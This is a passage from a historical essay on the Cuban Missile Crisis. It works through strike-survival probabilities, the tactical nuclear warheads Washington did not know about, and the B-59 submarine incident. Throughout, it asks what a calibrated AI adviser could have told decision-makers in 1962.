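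A simple calculation shows how different. As an illustration, suppose there are 24 launchers, as there would be at six sites with four each, and the strike destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 24 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 24 times, which is about 8%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92%

The table gives the result for other numbers from the meetings. Eight and twelve are the CIA's low and high estimates of missiles ready to fire, and 32 is the number of sites with enough equipment to be worth bombing.

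| Targets | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 72% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 97% |

To have a 90% chance of destroying all 24, the pilots would have needed to destroy each launcher with a probability of about 99.6%.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival was independent of the others'. Cloud over one valley might save every launcher in it, and good weather everywhere might let the strike destroy them all. If the launchers always survived or died together, there would be a 90% chance of destroying all of them and a 10% chance of destroying none. Only then would McCone's version and Taylor's mean the same thing. The launchers' fates were presumably partly linked, so 92% is probably too high.

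A launcher that survived the first wave of bombers might also not have fired a nuclear missile. On 20 October McCone admitted that nobody knew for certain whether the warheads had arrived. The crews needed hours to prepare a missile, and the planners expected a second wave to follow the first fairly quickly. If that wave also destroyed nine in ten of the remaining launchers, the chance that at least one of the 24 survived would fall to about 21%. But the launchers were mobile, so the survivors might have moved before the second wave arrived.

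The strike would also have missed the missiles that nobody had found. American officials assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30. Destroying 90% of those 30 would have left 3, plus the 18 that the pilots couldn't aim at, so the strike would have removed about 56% of the total. That is much closer than 90% to McNamara's estimate on 20 October, which was two-thirds at best. Many of the remaining missiles would have had no launcher, though, since officials had found most of the launchers.

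McNamara later recalled in Time that Sweeney had warned of "one or two or five left", and that he knew then that Kennedy would choose the blockade. But according to the minutes, Kennedy had said the day before that he was ready to go ahead with a blockade, so the warning probably confirmed his choice more than it caused it.

A data-driven adviser would have been good at this part of the problem. Without any information from Moscow, it could have checked what the 90% referred to, multiplied the figures and kept the undiscovered missiles in the total.

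### A decision rule with a missing number

Even if a president knows that some missiles would survive a strike, he still has to compare the risks of striking with the risks of holding back before deciding.

Call the cost of a nuclear war W and the cost of leaving the missiles in Cuba M. Let p be the probability of nuclear war if the United States bombs the missiles, and q the probability if it does not. The expected cost of bombing is p × W. The expected cost of holding back is q × W + M. Bombing is better only if the first amount is smaller, which rearranges to

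p − q < M ÷ W

The air strike is justified only if it adds less to the probability of nuclear war than the harm of leaving the missiles divided by the harm of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as living with the missiles, the strike must add less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of war. If it would be 100 times as bad, the limit is 1 percentage point.

This version unfairly favors the strike because it assumes that bombing would remove all the missiles and do no other harm. McNamara expected a strike to kill several thousand Russians and to lead almost inevitably to an invasion. This version also assumes that the missiles would stay permanently without a strike, although the blockade might get them removed. If the blockade had an even chance of doing so, the expected harm from holding back would halve, and so would the limit.

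Taylor could have accepted the rule and still wanted to bomb. When Rusk asked whether the United States dared to attack missiles that were ready to fire, Taylor answered that they were less likely to be used if attacked than if left in place. He thought q was larger than p, so a strike would make nuclear war less likely. McNamara thought the Soviets would have to make a very major response to a strike, and that events could then run out of control into general war. The two men had read the same intelligence but disagreed about whether p or q was larger.

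No data could have settled how likely an air strike was to lead to general war, because no country had ever bombed another country's nuclear missiles. The intelligence agencies considered the question on 19 October, in a paper reprinted as Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* (1962). They believed that Soviet leaders would not deliberately start a general war, but recognised "the possibility" that Moscow would miscalculate again and that a chain of reactions would end in one. They did not put a number on that possibility, so a reader could take it to mean one chance in 20 or one in 5,000. With a limit on acceptable risk of one in 1,000, those readings lead to opposite advice.

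Bayes' theorem would not have filled the gap. Zlotnick warned that analysts usually have little evidence about how a foreign government would react to something the United States has not yet done. A machine could have produced a precise figure for p, but it would still have been somebody's guess.

The chance that the blockade would work was just as uncertain, and the experts got it wrong. On 22 October, the CIA's *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith* told McCone that the Soviets would not promise to withdraw the missiles. Khrushchev promised to withdraw them six days later. A machine that took the CIA's view as its input would have underrated the blockade.

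On 16 October a machine would quite possibly have advised the air strike, since most of the plans and discussion concerned bombing. By 20 October a careful machine should have told Kennedy that it couldn't estimate how much bombing would add to the risk of war, and that bombing was justified only if it was almost certain to add nothing. A blockade also left him free to order a strike later, whereas a strike couldn't be undone. Waiting had drawbacks, because more missiles became ready each week and Taylor might have been right about the camouflage. Given what Washington knew, a blockade would still have been the sounder advice, provided that the machine was designed to treat nuclear war as vastly worse than Soviet missiles in Cuba.

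### Two imagined machines

The Brookings commentary argues that a cautious machine would have advised bombing the missiles, and it gives several reasons. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and the year before they had tried to overthrow Castro. No sensor could prove that there were no warheads on the island. The machine might also have been trained on many imaginary scenarios built from the conventional wisdom of the day. The commentary credits Kennedy with resisting the case for a strike because he had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched his government botch the Bay of Pigs. It grants that a very good AI might also have advised restraint, but concludes that the ban on letting AI start a nuclear war should extend to conventional attacks on nuclear weapons.

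Part of the argument rests on the claim that almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. That is roughly right for the first two days, when the military option dominated, but by 20 October only the Joint Chiefs, Bundy and perhaps one or two others still wanted to strike first. On 21 October Robert Kennedy and McCone both advised against a surprise attack, and McNamara opposed bombing the next morning.

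On 16 October Kennedy himself was certain that the known missiles had to be taken out. He changed his mind over several days of argument, and several of his advisers favored a blockade before he did, so he was not a lone president holding out against them. Having time and people around him who disagreed seems to have protected him. If a machine had given one confident answer on the first morning, he might have lost both.

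Brookings's argument is more convincing when applied to the Joint Chiefs. They knew the doctrine best, assumed that Moscow would not start a nuclear war, and never stopped supporting the strike. A machine trained on their manuals and war plans would probably have recommended the strike too. Robert Kennedy had said that a surprise attack would be like Pearl Harbor, and Taylor complained to the chiefs that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected "the good people at the White House". The machine might have treated this moral objection the same way.

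But American officials had written down arguments against a strike as well as war plans. McNamara told the council that a surprise attack was contrary to American tradition, and the intelligence agencies had warned in writing that a strike could escalate. Training data that included all of this would have contained good arguments on both sides, so the Brookings result depends on its choice of training documents.

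In the journal paper that Scimex summarised, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler (2024) argue that AI could have helped leaders in 1962 see the other side's fear. A government that arms itself out of fear can look aggressive to its rival, and an AI that doesn't share the leaders' emotions might help them distinguish between an opponent's possible motives. Holmes and Wheeler want people to oversee the AI because it cannot feel fear or trust, which influence what leaders do.

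Records from the time support them in one respect. In September, US intelligence estimators had written that Moscow and Havana feared an American attempt to overthrow Castro. The CIA's first memorandum on the missiles, reproduced in the agency's *Crisis, October 16-28, 1962*, also explained them as a way to deter American intervention. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy on 18 October, he accused the United States of planning to invade Cuba. Yet the estimate of 19 October opened with a different motive, to show that the balance of power had shifted in Moscow's favour.

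An AI adviser using all four papers could have raised the question of whether the fear of invasion persisted. If it did, Kennedy could have offered a promise not to invade and given up little by doing so. Rusk came close to this on 20 October when he suggested sending a United Nations group to Cuba to reassure people who feared an invasion. Khrushchev asked for such a promise on 26 October, and it became part of the settlement. A machine could therefore have improved the advice using papers already in Washington.

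Seeing the fear did not always lead to the right conclusion, though. Kent's analysts saw it in September but thought it would keep the Soviet Union from provoking the United States. Instead, the Soviet Union was frightened enough to take the enormous risk of putting missiles in Cuba.

A program that had read every Soviet speech might also predict decisions that fit Marxist doctrine but that Khrushchev would never have considered. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin, staffed partly by former Communists, to predict Soviet decisions. The group produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that, in his view, no actual Soviet leader would have looked at.

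Brookings disagrees with Holmes and Wheeler mostly because each assumes the machine has learned something different. The Brookings machine has learned American doctrine, so its advice resembles Taylor's. Holmes and Wheeler's has learned about the motives of opponents, so its advice is closer to that of Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well and was one of the first to suggest a blockade. But even Thompson, on 20 October, wanted an air strike after the blockade, with enough warning for the Russians at the sites to get away.

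## Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that Washington did not know about

If an air strike had led to an invasion of Cuba, as McNamara expected, American troops would have faced Soviet forces with about 100 nuclear warheads that nobody in ExComm knew about.

### The warheads and the troops

The best count comes from an order to send the warheads home. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, on 20 November to ship back 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft, which makes 98. (Trostnik, meaning "reed", and Pavlov were the two men's code names.)

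The cruise missiles, called FKRs, had a range of 111 miles. By Morgan's account, their warheads had yields of 2 to 20 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. The Luna, which NATO called the Frog, was a shorter-range rocket with a 2-kiloton warhead. The bombs were for IL-28 light bombers.

Morgan counts 104 tactical warheads because he includes six for a coastal-defence missile called the Sopka. Malinovsky's list has no Sopka warheads, and a count of 98 also fits the totals better. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles, 24 for longer-range missiles that never arrived, and 4 for submarine torpedoes. Together with the 98, these make 162, the total that Russian officials later gave, according to the Nuclear Museum.

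The museum puts the Soviet force at 41,902 soldiers, while the National Security Archive says almost 43,000. American estimates were far lower. Dobbs reports that on 20 October McNamara told Kennedy there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Maver (2023) quotes Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in Kennedy's White House, as writing that ExComm had a CIA estimate of 10,000 troops.

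| | In Cuba | What Washington believed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces | About 42,000 | Roughly 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Warheads for medium-range missiles | 36 | Probably there, but nobody knew where |
| Cruise missile warheads | 80 | None, because analysts took the missiles for conventional coastal defences |
| Luna warheads | 12 | Unconfirmed, though analysts saw a launcher on 25 October |
| Bombs for IL-28s | 6 | Unconfirmed, though analysts had seen the bombers |

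### What better analysis could have found

Some of these facts were missing from American records of the time. The first warheads came on the freighter *Indigirka*, which reached Cuba on 4 October, and no American source reported what it was carrying. Warheads are easy to hide because they are small. *Memorandum from R. Malinovsky to N.S. Khrushchev, 6 September 1962* (Malinovsky, 1962) described carrying four at a time in a transport plane, so all twelve Luna warheads would have fit in three planes. The troops stayed below deck by day on the voyage, and most wore civilian clothes. But a program could have compared the estimate of 10,000 men with the number of ships the Americans had watched sailing to Cuba, and might have noticed that the estimate looked low.

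American photographs captured other evidence, but analysts misread it. They mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for Sopkas with conventional warheads. According to Dobbs, low-flying planes repeatedly photographed bunkers near the towns of Bejucal and Managua, and the CIA's deputy director told ExComm that Bejucal was the "best candidate" for a nuclear store. Analysts dismissed both sites because each had a single security fence, while nuclear stores in the Soviet Union had several. Dobbs later concluded from the original film and interviews with Soviet veterans that the two bunkers were the main hiding places.

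A machine could easily have repeated that mistake. If it had been trained only on pictures from the Soviet Union, it would have learned that warheads sit behind several fences and given Bejucal a low score. To do better, it would have had to account for the possibility that soldiers in a hurry on a tropical island might not build everything they had at home.

The Luna was harder to judge because it could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a photograph of the launcher didn't show which. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes three attempts to assess the threat. On 29 October the Defense Intelligence Agency reported a Luna in Cuba but did not discuss nuclear warheads. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that, if nobody used nuclear weapons, the invasion plan was "adequate and feasible" and the United States could expect about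 18,500 casualties in the first ten days. He wrote that there was "no experience factor upon which to base an estimate of casualties" in a nuclear battle. On 14 November the agency said Soviet units had "a possible nuclear capability".

Schlesinger therefore exaggerated when he wrote that no one in Washington dreamed of tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, since Taylor and McCone both thought them possible. But Taylor did not spell out the danger until his memo of 2 November. The Joint Chiefs had recommended air strikes and an invasion six days earlier, on 27 October, two days after analysts spotted the launcher.

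No sensor could have located the warheads or shown whether Pliyev was allowed to fire them. In November Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, assured Fidel Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads, and historians with access to Soviet documents still disagree about Pliyev's authority.

### Who was allowed to fire

American officials learned about the tactical warheads in January 1992, at a Havana conference for people who had taken part in the crisis. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, stunned McNamara by telling the conference that the weapons had been in Cuba. He also said that Moscow had authorised their use if American troops landed. If he was right, Moscow had predelegated the decision to use them.

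Gribkov supported this with a draft order dated 8 September 1962, which would have let the commanders in Cuba decide to use tactical nuclear weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said Malinovsky had given the same permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba.

Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, rejected that account, arguing that Malinovsky considered giving Pliyev this authority but decided against it, and that Pliyev never had it during the crisis. An order that Malinovsky did sign supports his argument. Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*, reserved the decision to use Soviet forces in combat for the Soviet government. They told the cruise missile regiment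 in eastern Cuba to be ready to strike the American naval base at Guantanamo on a signal from the General Staff in Moscow. They also assigned Lunas to three infantry regiments but did not specify who could release the Lunas' nuclear warheads.

Soviet leaders changed their position on using the tactical weapons during the crisis. Notes of a 22 October meeting of the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, published in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, show that the leaders discussed using these weapons, but not the long-range missiles, if American airborne troops landed. Malinovsky wanted to wait until one in the morning to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using atomic weapons. He then cabled Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with everything except the missile division and the nuclear warheads.

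According to Kramer, Pliyev told Moscow on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the tactical ones for launch if an invasion looked imminent. Moscow refused to allow either. The next day Malinovsky (1962) sent another telegram, which "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev was prohibited from using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow and listed the cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft by name.

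The National Security Archive treats this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had less reason to forbid something its officers didn't think they were allowed to do. But Malinovsky wrote "confirm", which suggests he was repeating an earlier ban. Pliyev's request also counts against Gribkov's version, because a general who asks for authority presumably doesn't think he has it. Both points are weaker if Pliyev had oral permission in the summer and lost it on 22 October. That would fit most of the evidence, but no document published so far proves it.

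### Would Soviet officers have used them?

Pliyev's men could have fired the weapons without permission. Kramer thinks the rules held up well but agrees that the weapons had no technical locks. Dobbs adds that if communications had failed, control would have passed in practice to the officer in charge of each battery. A major commanded the cruise missiles that Soviet troops had moved to within fifteen miles of Guantanamo and aimed at the base. Soviet officers in Cuba did break an explicit order from Khrushchev on 27 October, when they expected an invasion and shot down a U-2.

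The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* says that an invasion would "most likely" have led Soviet forces to use tactical nuclear weapons on Guantanamo and the landing beaches. The National Security Archive goes further and says that in all likelihood Soviet forces "would most definitely" have used them in a first salvo.

There are good reasons to doubt that Soviet forces would have used the tactical weapons. They stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and Kramer points out that an officer who wanted to fire one without orders would have needed help from people all along the chain of command. Khrushchev's reply to Castro, who had urged a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, convinced Kramer that Khrushchev would not have ordered nuclear use whatever happened to Cuba. The commander of the warheads, whose recollections the National Security Archive (2022) posted,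 warned that "only madmen could unleash a war" with tactical nuclear weapons. But he wrote that some thirty years later, when it was easier to be cautious, and the veterans who remembered having oral permission were also looking back thirty years.

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, calls the crisis an "evidence-rich environment" in which later researchers could test many of the beliefs that had driven the decisions. Archives work well for testing beliefs about Khrushchev's motives, but they are less useful here because they can show only what a Soviet major's orders were, not what he would have done with American marines coming ashore and his radio dead. From this evidence, it seems quite likely to me that Soviet troops would have used tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, but "most definitely" is too strong.

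### Adding the hidden fact to the advice

Some invented probabilities can illustrate how much this secret matters to an adviser. Suppose that if the tactical warheads are in Cuba, there is a 40% chance that Soviet officers use one against an invasion, and a 50% chance that the fighting then grows into a general nuclear war. With the warheads there, an invasion has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of ending in general war.

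An air strike might lead to an invasion, and so might a failed blockade. Put those chances at 50% and 10%. For each option:

risk of general war = chance the warheads are there × chance of an invasion × 20%

| Option | Adviser gives the warheads a 5% chance | 25% chance | Adviser knows they are there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invade | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Air strike | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Blockade | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

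These figures leave out every other route to nuclear war, such as a clash over Berlin. Even so, an adviser who had almost ruled out the warheads would find the invasion twenty times as dangerous after learning they were there. The extra risk of nuclear war from choosing an air strike over a blockade would rise from 0.4 to 8 percentage points. Under the decision rule for the air strike, a president who thinks nuclear war is 100 times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba should accept at most 1 extra point. The strike is therefore acceptable at the 0.4 points in the first column but far over the limit at the 8 points in the last.

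The 50% chance of escalation is a guess, but Taylor's memo makes it hard to argue for a very low probability. He told Kennedy that if Cuban leaders were "foolhardy" enough to use nuclear weapons, American forces could respond at once with overwhelming nuclear force against military targets. Tens of thousands of Soviet troops were living among those targets.

A supporter of the air strike could use the same secret to argue for attacking sooner, because the tactical weapons became more dangerous as the crisis went on. Soviet crews unloaded more of the warheads from another ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, and Pliyev wanted to move warheads closer to their missiles. Suppose that an invasion on 20 October would have faced only a 20% chance of nuclear use, half the later figure, and, generously, that the troops could have sailed that day. The risk of general war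 from invading early is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The risk from waiting is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, multiplied by the chance that waiting ends in an invasion anyway.

Attacking early is therefore safer only if that chance is above 50%. At 10%, waiting carries a 2% risk and is clearly better. An adviser who learned of the tactical nuclear weapons would favor hurrying or waiting depending on whether they thought war was coming regardless or the blockade might work.

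How much of the secret the adviser learns also matters. If Kennedy had learned that most of the warheads were in two bunkers, he would have had two tempting targets instead of a couple of dozen launchers. But if the bombs had missed, or if some warheads had already left the bunkers, Soviet officers who still had warheads would have been under attack and perhaps out of touch with Moscow, which is the situation the unsigned order described.

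Signs of nuclear-capable weapons did not always make American planners more careful, either. In mid-November an Air Force colonel, apparently worried about the IL-28s, proposed adding Cuban military installations to the target list for a nuclear war.

Khrushchev kept the tactical weapons secret, so they deterred nobody. Morgan argues that he could have removed the uncertainty by announcing them, since they couldn't reach the American mainland but might have deterred an invasion.

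### What an adviser could have said without it

A well-calibrated adviser's probabilities match how often things happen, so about 30% of the things it gives a 30% chance turn out to be true. On 26 October 1962 it would have had no way to know about the 98 warheads, but it could have known that the Luna could carry a nuclear warhead and that the Soviet Union had just secretly sent much bigger nuclear weapons to the same island.

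It could also have worked out that the lack of sightings was weak evidence. American intelligence had not seen any warheads for the medium-range missiles either, yet officials assumed they were there. Officials had a reason to treat the Luna differently, because unlike a medium-range missile, it was useful without a nuclear warhead. That justifies a lower probability that nuclear warheads for the Lunas were in Cuba, but not one close to zero.

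Suppose the adviser starts with a 30% chance that tactical warheads are in Cuba, and thinks that American reconnaissance would miss them 95% of the time if they were. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 29%

The failed search should lower the estimate by about one percentage point, but an adviser that treats "no evidence of warheads" as "no warheads" lowers it by thirty. Software can easily make this mistake. If an analyst leaves the warheads box blank and the program stores the blank as a zero, the program will treat the island as free of tactical nuclear weapons in every later calculation.

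With the invented figures above, the air strike fails the 1-point test whenever the chance of warheads is above one in eight. An AI adviser that said "perhaps one in four" would have given the same advice as one that knew the warheads were there. On 27 October, when the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion, it could have told Kennedy that Soviet troops might well have nuclear weapons to use on the beaches, that not having seen any was weak evidence that there were none, and that a landing was the worst option if they did. This advice doesn't require an exact probability, because the blockade has the lowest risk in every column. It assumes that the blockade was less likely than a strike to end in an invasion, which McNamara would have accepted but Taylor might not have.

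The timing limits how much credit the adviser deserves. Kennedy announced the blockade three days before anyone spotted a Luna launcher, so the sighting could not have influenced that choice. It could only have helped him resist later pressure to invade.

Hindsight could also inflate the starting figure of 30%. One check is to ask the adviser about places where the answer was different. Kramer writes that by 1962 Moscow was supplying nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles to its East European allies while keeping all the warheads under Soviet control. Under agreements from 1961 and 1962, the Soviet Union would send warheads to Czechoslovakia in an emergency, but there was no treaty to keep them there permanently until 1965. An adviser that assumed every nuclear-capable launcher had a warhead nearby would have been right about Cuba and probably wrong about Czechoslovakia.

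Testers also need to check whether the wording of a question changes the adviser's answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw more room for other outcomes when they answered the second. Testers could ask an adviser separately for the chance that Cuba held tactical warheads and the chance that it held none, and see whether the two add up to 100%.

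The adviser would have needed to keep considering that there might be tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba even after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, explains that the Soviet Union originally planned to leave these weapons in Cuba and train Cubans on the launchers, while apparently keeping custody of the warheads at first. Castro begged Mikoyan to let him keep the weapons and pointed out that the Americans didn't know about them. Mikoyan refused on 22 November, citing an "unpublished law" against handing over nuclear weapons, which he had probably made up. For part of that month, American officers planned air attacks on the IL-28s and kept ships ready for an invasion. The last tactical warheads did not leave Cuba until 1 December.

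## The submarine B-59 and its nuclear torpedo

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba, each carrying a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead. The United States did not know about these torpedoes either when its ships and aircraft brought three of the submarines to the surface. The captain of one of them, B-59, may have ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo on 27 October, the day a Soviet battery shot down the U-2.

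### The surfacing signal

Kennedy worried about submarines before the Navy found B-59. According to Pentagon journals published by the National Security Archive, he called the Pentagon on 23 October to forbid depth-charge attacks meant to make submarines surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed "noise type" attacks with practice depth charges, which are about as powerful as hand grenades.

The State Department's *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962) explained the new procedure to the Soviet government. American forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a sonar code meaning "rise to surface", and the submarine should then surface heading east.

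ExComm discussed the procedure on the morning of 24 October. In a transcript posted by the National Security Archive, the diplomat Alexis Johnson says he has sent it to Moscow but has received no acknowledgement. The recording is partly unclear where the group discusses whether the message could have reached the submarines. Kennedy asked what the United States would do if a submarine sank an American destroyer. Taylor explained how the Navy would protect the destroyer, and the group moved on to the signals without answering Kennedy's question.

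It is still uncertain whether B-59 received the procedure. Drent (2003) writes in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that it did, in Moscow's radio broadcast of 25 October. That detail comes from a book by Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer who interviewed Russian submariners but also invented a lot of dialogue. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received the message. However, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, died before those interviews, so they don't settle whether his submarine received it.

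### The hunt on 27 October

An American patrol plane spotted B-59 on 25 October. Two days later the carrier *Randolph*'s aircraft and destroyers were tracking it northeast of the blockade line. According to a National Security Archive chronology based partly on the ships' logs, the destroyer *Beale* signalled with practice depth charges and sonar at 16:59 and got no response. Half an hour later another destroyer, the *Cony*, dropped five hand grenades. B-59 surfaced at about 20:50 with its batteries running low.

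Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, described the hours under water in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature was 45–50°C in most compartments, carbon dioxide had reached a dangerous level, and men were fainting. He compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer.

Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also on board. His 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, gives similar temperatures and also mentions fainting sailors. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, he said, and the crews learned about the crisis from snatches of American public radio. Moscow broadcast to the submarines once a day, at four in the afternoon local time. To receive the broadcast, a submarine had to raise an antenna above the water in daylight,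 while American planes were searching for it.

The signal would have been hard to recognise even for a crew that had received the procedure. It was supposed to be four or five explosions, but Drent describes aircraft and then three destroyers dropping charges, so the crew probably heard many more. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the submarine's crew.

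### What the witnesses say about Savitsky

Orlov's account is the best known. He says that after an especially strong explosion, Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and that "we will die, but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

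Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and opened fire. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them or past them. He described this only as a possibility and didn't mention his own part in it.

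Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, which the National Security Archive later summarised. Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, left accounts. Peace News, a campaign magazine, describes these accounts based on Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky might have used the torpedo | What prevented it |
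|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Under water | Savitsky calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov. |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge with Savitsky | After surfacing, as a hypothetical | Savitsky could see again, and realised that the plane was firing past them. |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | A signals officer blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back. |
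| Leonenko | Aboard B-59, below the bridge | Under water, and again after surfacing | Savitsky changed his mind the first time. The second time, Arkhipov saw the *Cony* signalling an apology and told him to stop. |

The accounts agree that the crew had been through an ordeal and that something badly shook Savitsky. Three men who were on board, Orlov, Leonenko and the navigator Mikhailov, describe the underwater order, although two of them did so after Orlov's story was public. Orlov is the only source for Savitsky's outburst and his consultation with Arkhipov under water. The accounts of Arkhipov's intervention on the bridge come from people who were not there.

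The National Security Archive reads Arkhipov's talk as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. That reading seems too strong, because Arkhipov also said that Savitsky was physically unable to give any orders. But Arkhipov had a motive to play the incident down. A newspaper article had revealed it, and he opened his talk by attacking the article as a smear on the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention any incident on B-59. The archive infers that the commanders were keeping it secret, but they would also have had nothing to mention if no incident had happened.

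Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But in 2012 Ketov, presumably one of those commanders, described such an order.

Drent also doubts the gunfire. The carrier's Tracker planes had no machine guns, and their pilots didn't report firing anything. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the *Cony*, remembered a Neptune, not a Tracker, dropping incendiary devices that gave off blinding flashes to take photographs. Those devices might explain much of what the Soviet officers saw, though Leonenko remembered tracer bullets.

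Less evidence supports the popular story that three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov voted against. Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov describes a vote. Arms Control Wonk (2010) tells the story of a vote but warns about the reliability of oral histories.

Even if Savitsky did order the torpedo prepared, he might not have fired it. Huchthausen writes that Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, had the tube holding his nuclear torpedo prepared to impress a political officer, then told his men that he didn't intend to use it "because we would go up with it if we did". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded more cautiously that poor communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

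### An adviser in the White House

An AI adviser in the White House could have started with Johnson's missing acknowledgement. The signal was safe only if Moscow passed the procedure on, the submarine received it, and the crew recognised the explosions when they came. Suppose, for illustration, that Moscow had an 80% chance of passing it on, and that each submarine then had a 70% chance of receiving it and a 70% chance of recognising the signal. McCone had told Kennedy on 22 October that four submarines could reach Cuba within a week. If the four crews' chances were otherwise independent, the probability that all of them would understand was

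0.8 × (0.7 × 0.7)⁴ ≈ 5%

On those figures, there was a 95% chance that at least one crew would not understand the signals. Most crews who misunderstood would presumably not have fired a torpedo, but Kennedy should still have heard that the system was likely to fail with at least one crew. Berkoff's imagined machine would have ruled out explosive signals.

The adviser could also have compared officials' statements. According to the telegram, submarines "may surface" to identify themselves. On 24 October Arthur Sylvester, a Pentagon official, said that American forces would take action against submarines that ignored the signal. McNamara told ExComm that helicopters would push a submarine away by "the pressure of potential destruction". A captain could reasonably have taken the signal for an ultimatum, although the State Department called it harmless.

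The adviser would have had another chance to help on 27 October. At seven that morning McNamara told the Navy to avoid contact with the *Grozny*, a Soviet ship nearing the blockade line, because the situation was so tense. The same reasoning applied to B-59, so the adviser could have suggested that the destroyers keep following the submarine but stop dropping charges.

The adviser could have suggested that only if it knew about the hunt. The office log from Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, records no submarine incidents for 27 October, but another Navy chronology for the same day lists several submarine contacts. An adviser that could read only the log would not have known about B-59.

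No American record showed the nuclear torpedo, but an adviser could have considered the possibility. On 20 October the CIA warned that submarines might carry nuclear warheads to Cuba as cargo. American carriers had nuclear depth charges, so it was reasonable to ask whether Soviet submarines also carried nuclear weapons for their own use.

### An adviser with the destroyers

An AI adviser on the *Beale* or the *Cony* would have seen a fairly routine hunt, with a sonar contact, an approved procedure and no sign of a nuclear weapon. The Navy regularly used practice charges and grenades in exercises with American submarines, so past data would have shown that they were harmless. But those crews knew they were in an exercise, so their reactions were poor evidence of how an exhausted Soviet crew would respond during a real crisis.

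This adviser would probably have told the destroyers to continue. If asked a better question, it could have found a safer course in its data. A diesel submarine eventually has to surface to recharge its batteries, and Drent found that the Soviet submarines essentially ignored the signals and surfaced when they ran short of power or air, or when equipment failed. The destroyers could have followed B-59 on sonar and waited. On 30 October, with the blockade lifted, the crew of the American ship *Speed* reported contact with the submarine B-36 and said they had not tried the surfacing signals.

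McNamara's worry about losing an American ship was a good reason to track B-59, but a much weaker reason to set off explosions beside it.

### An adviser aboard B-59

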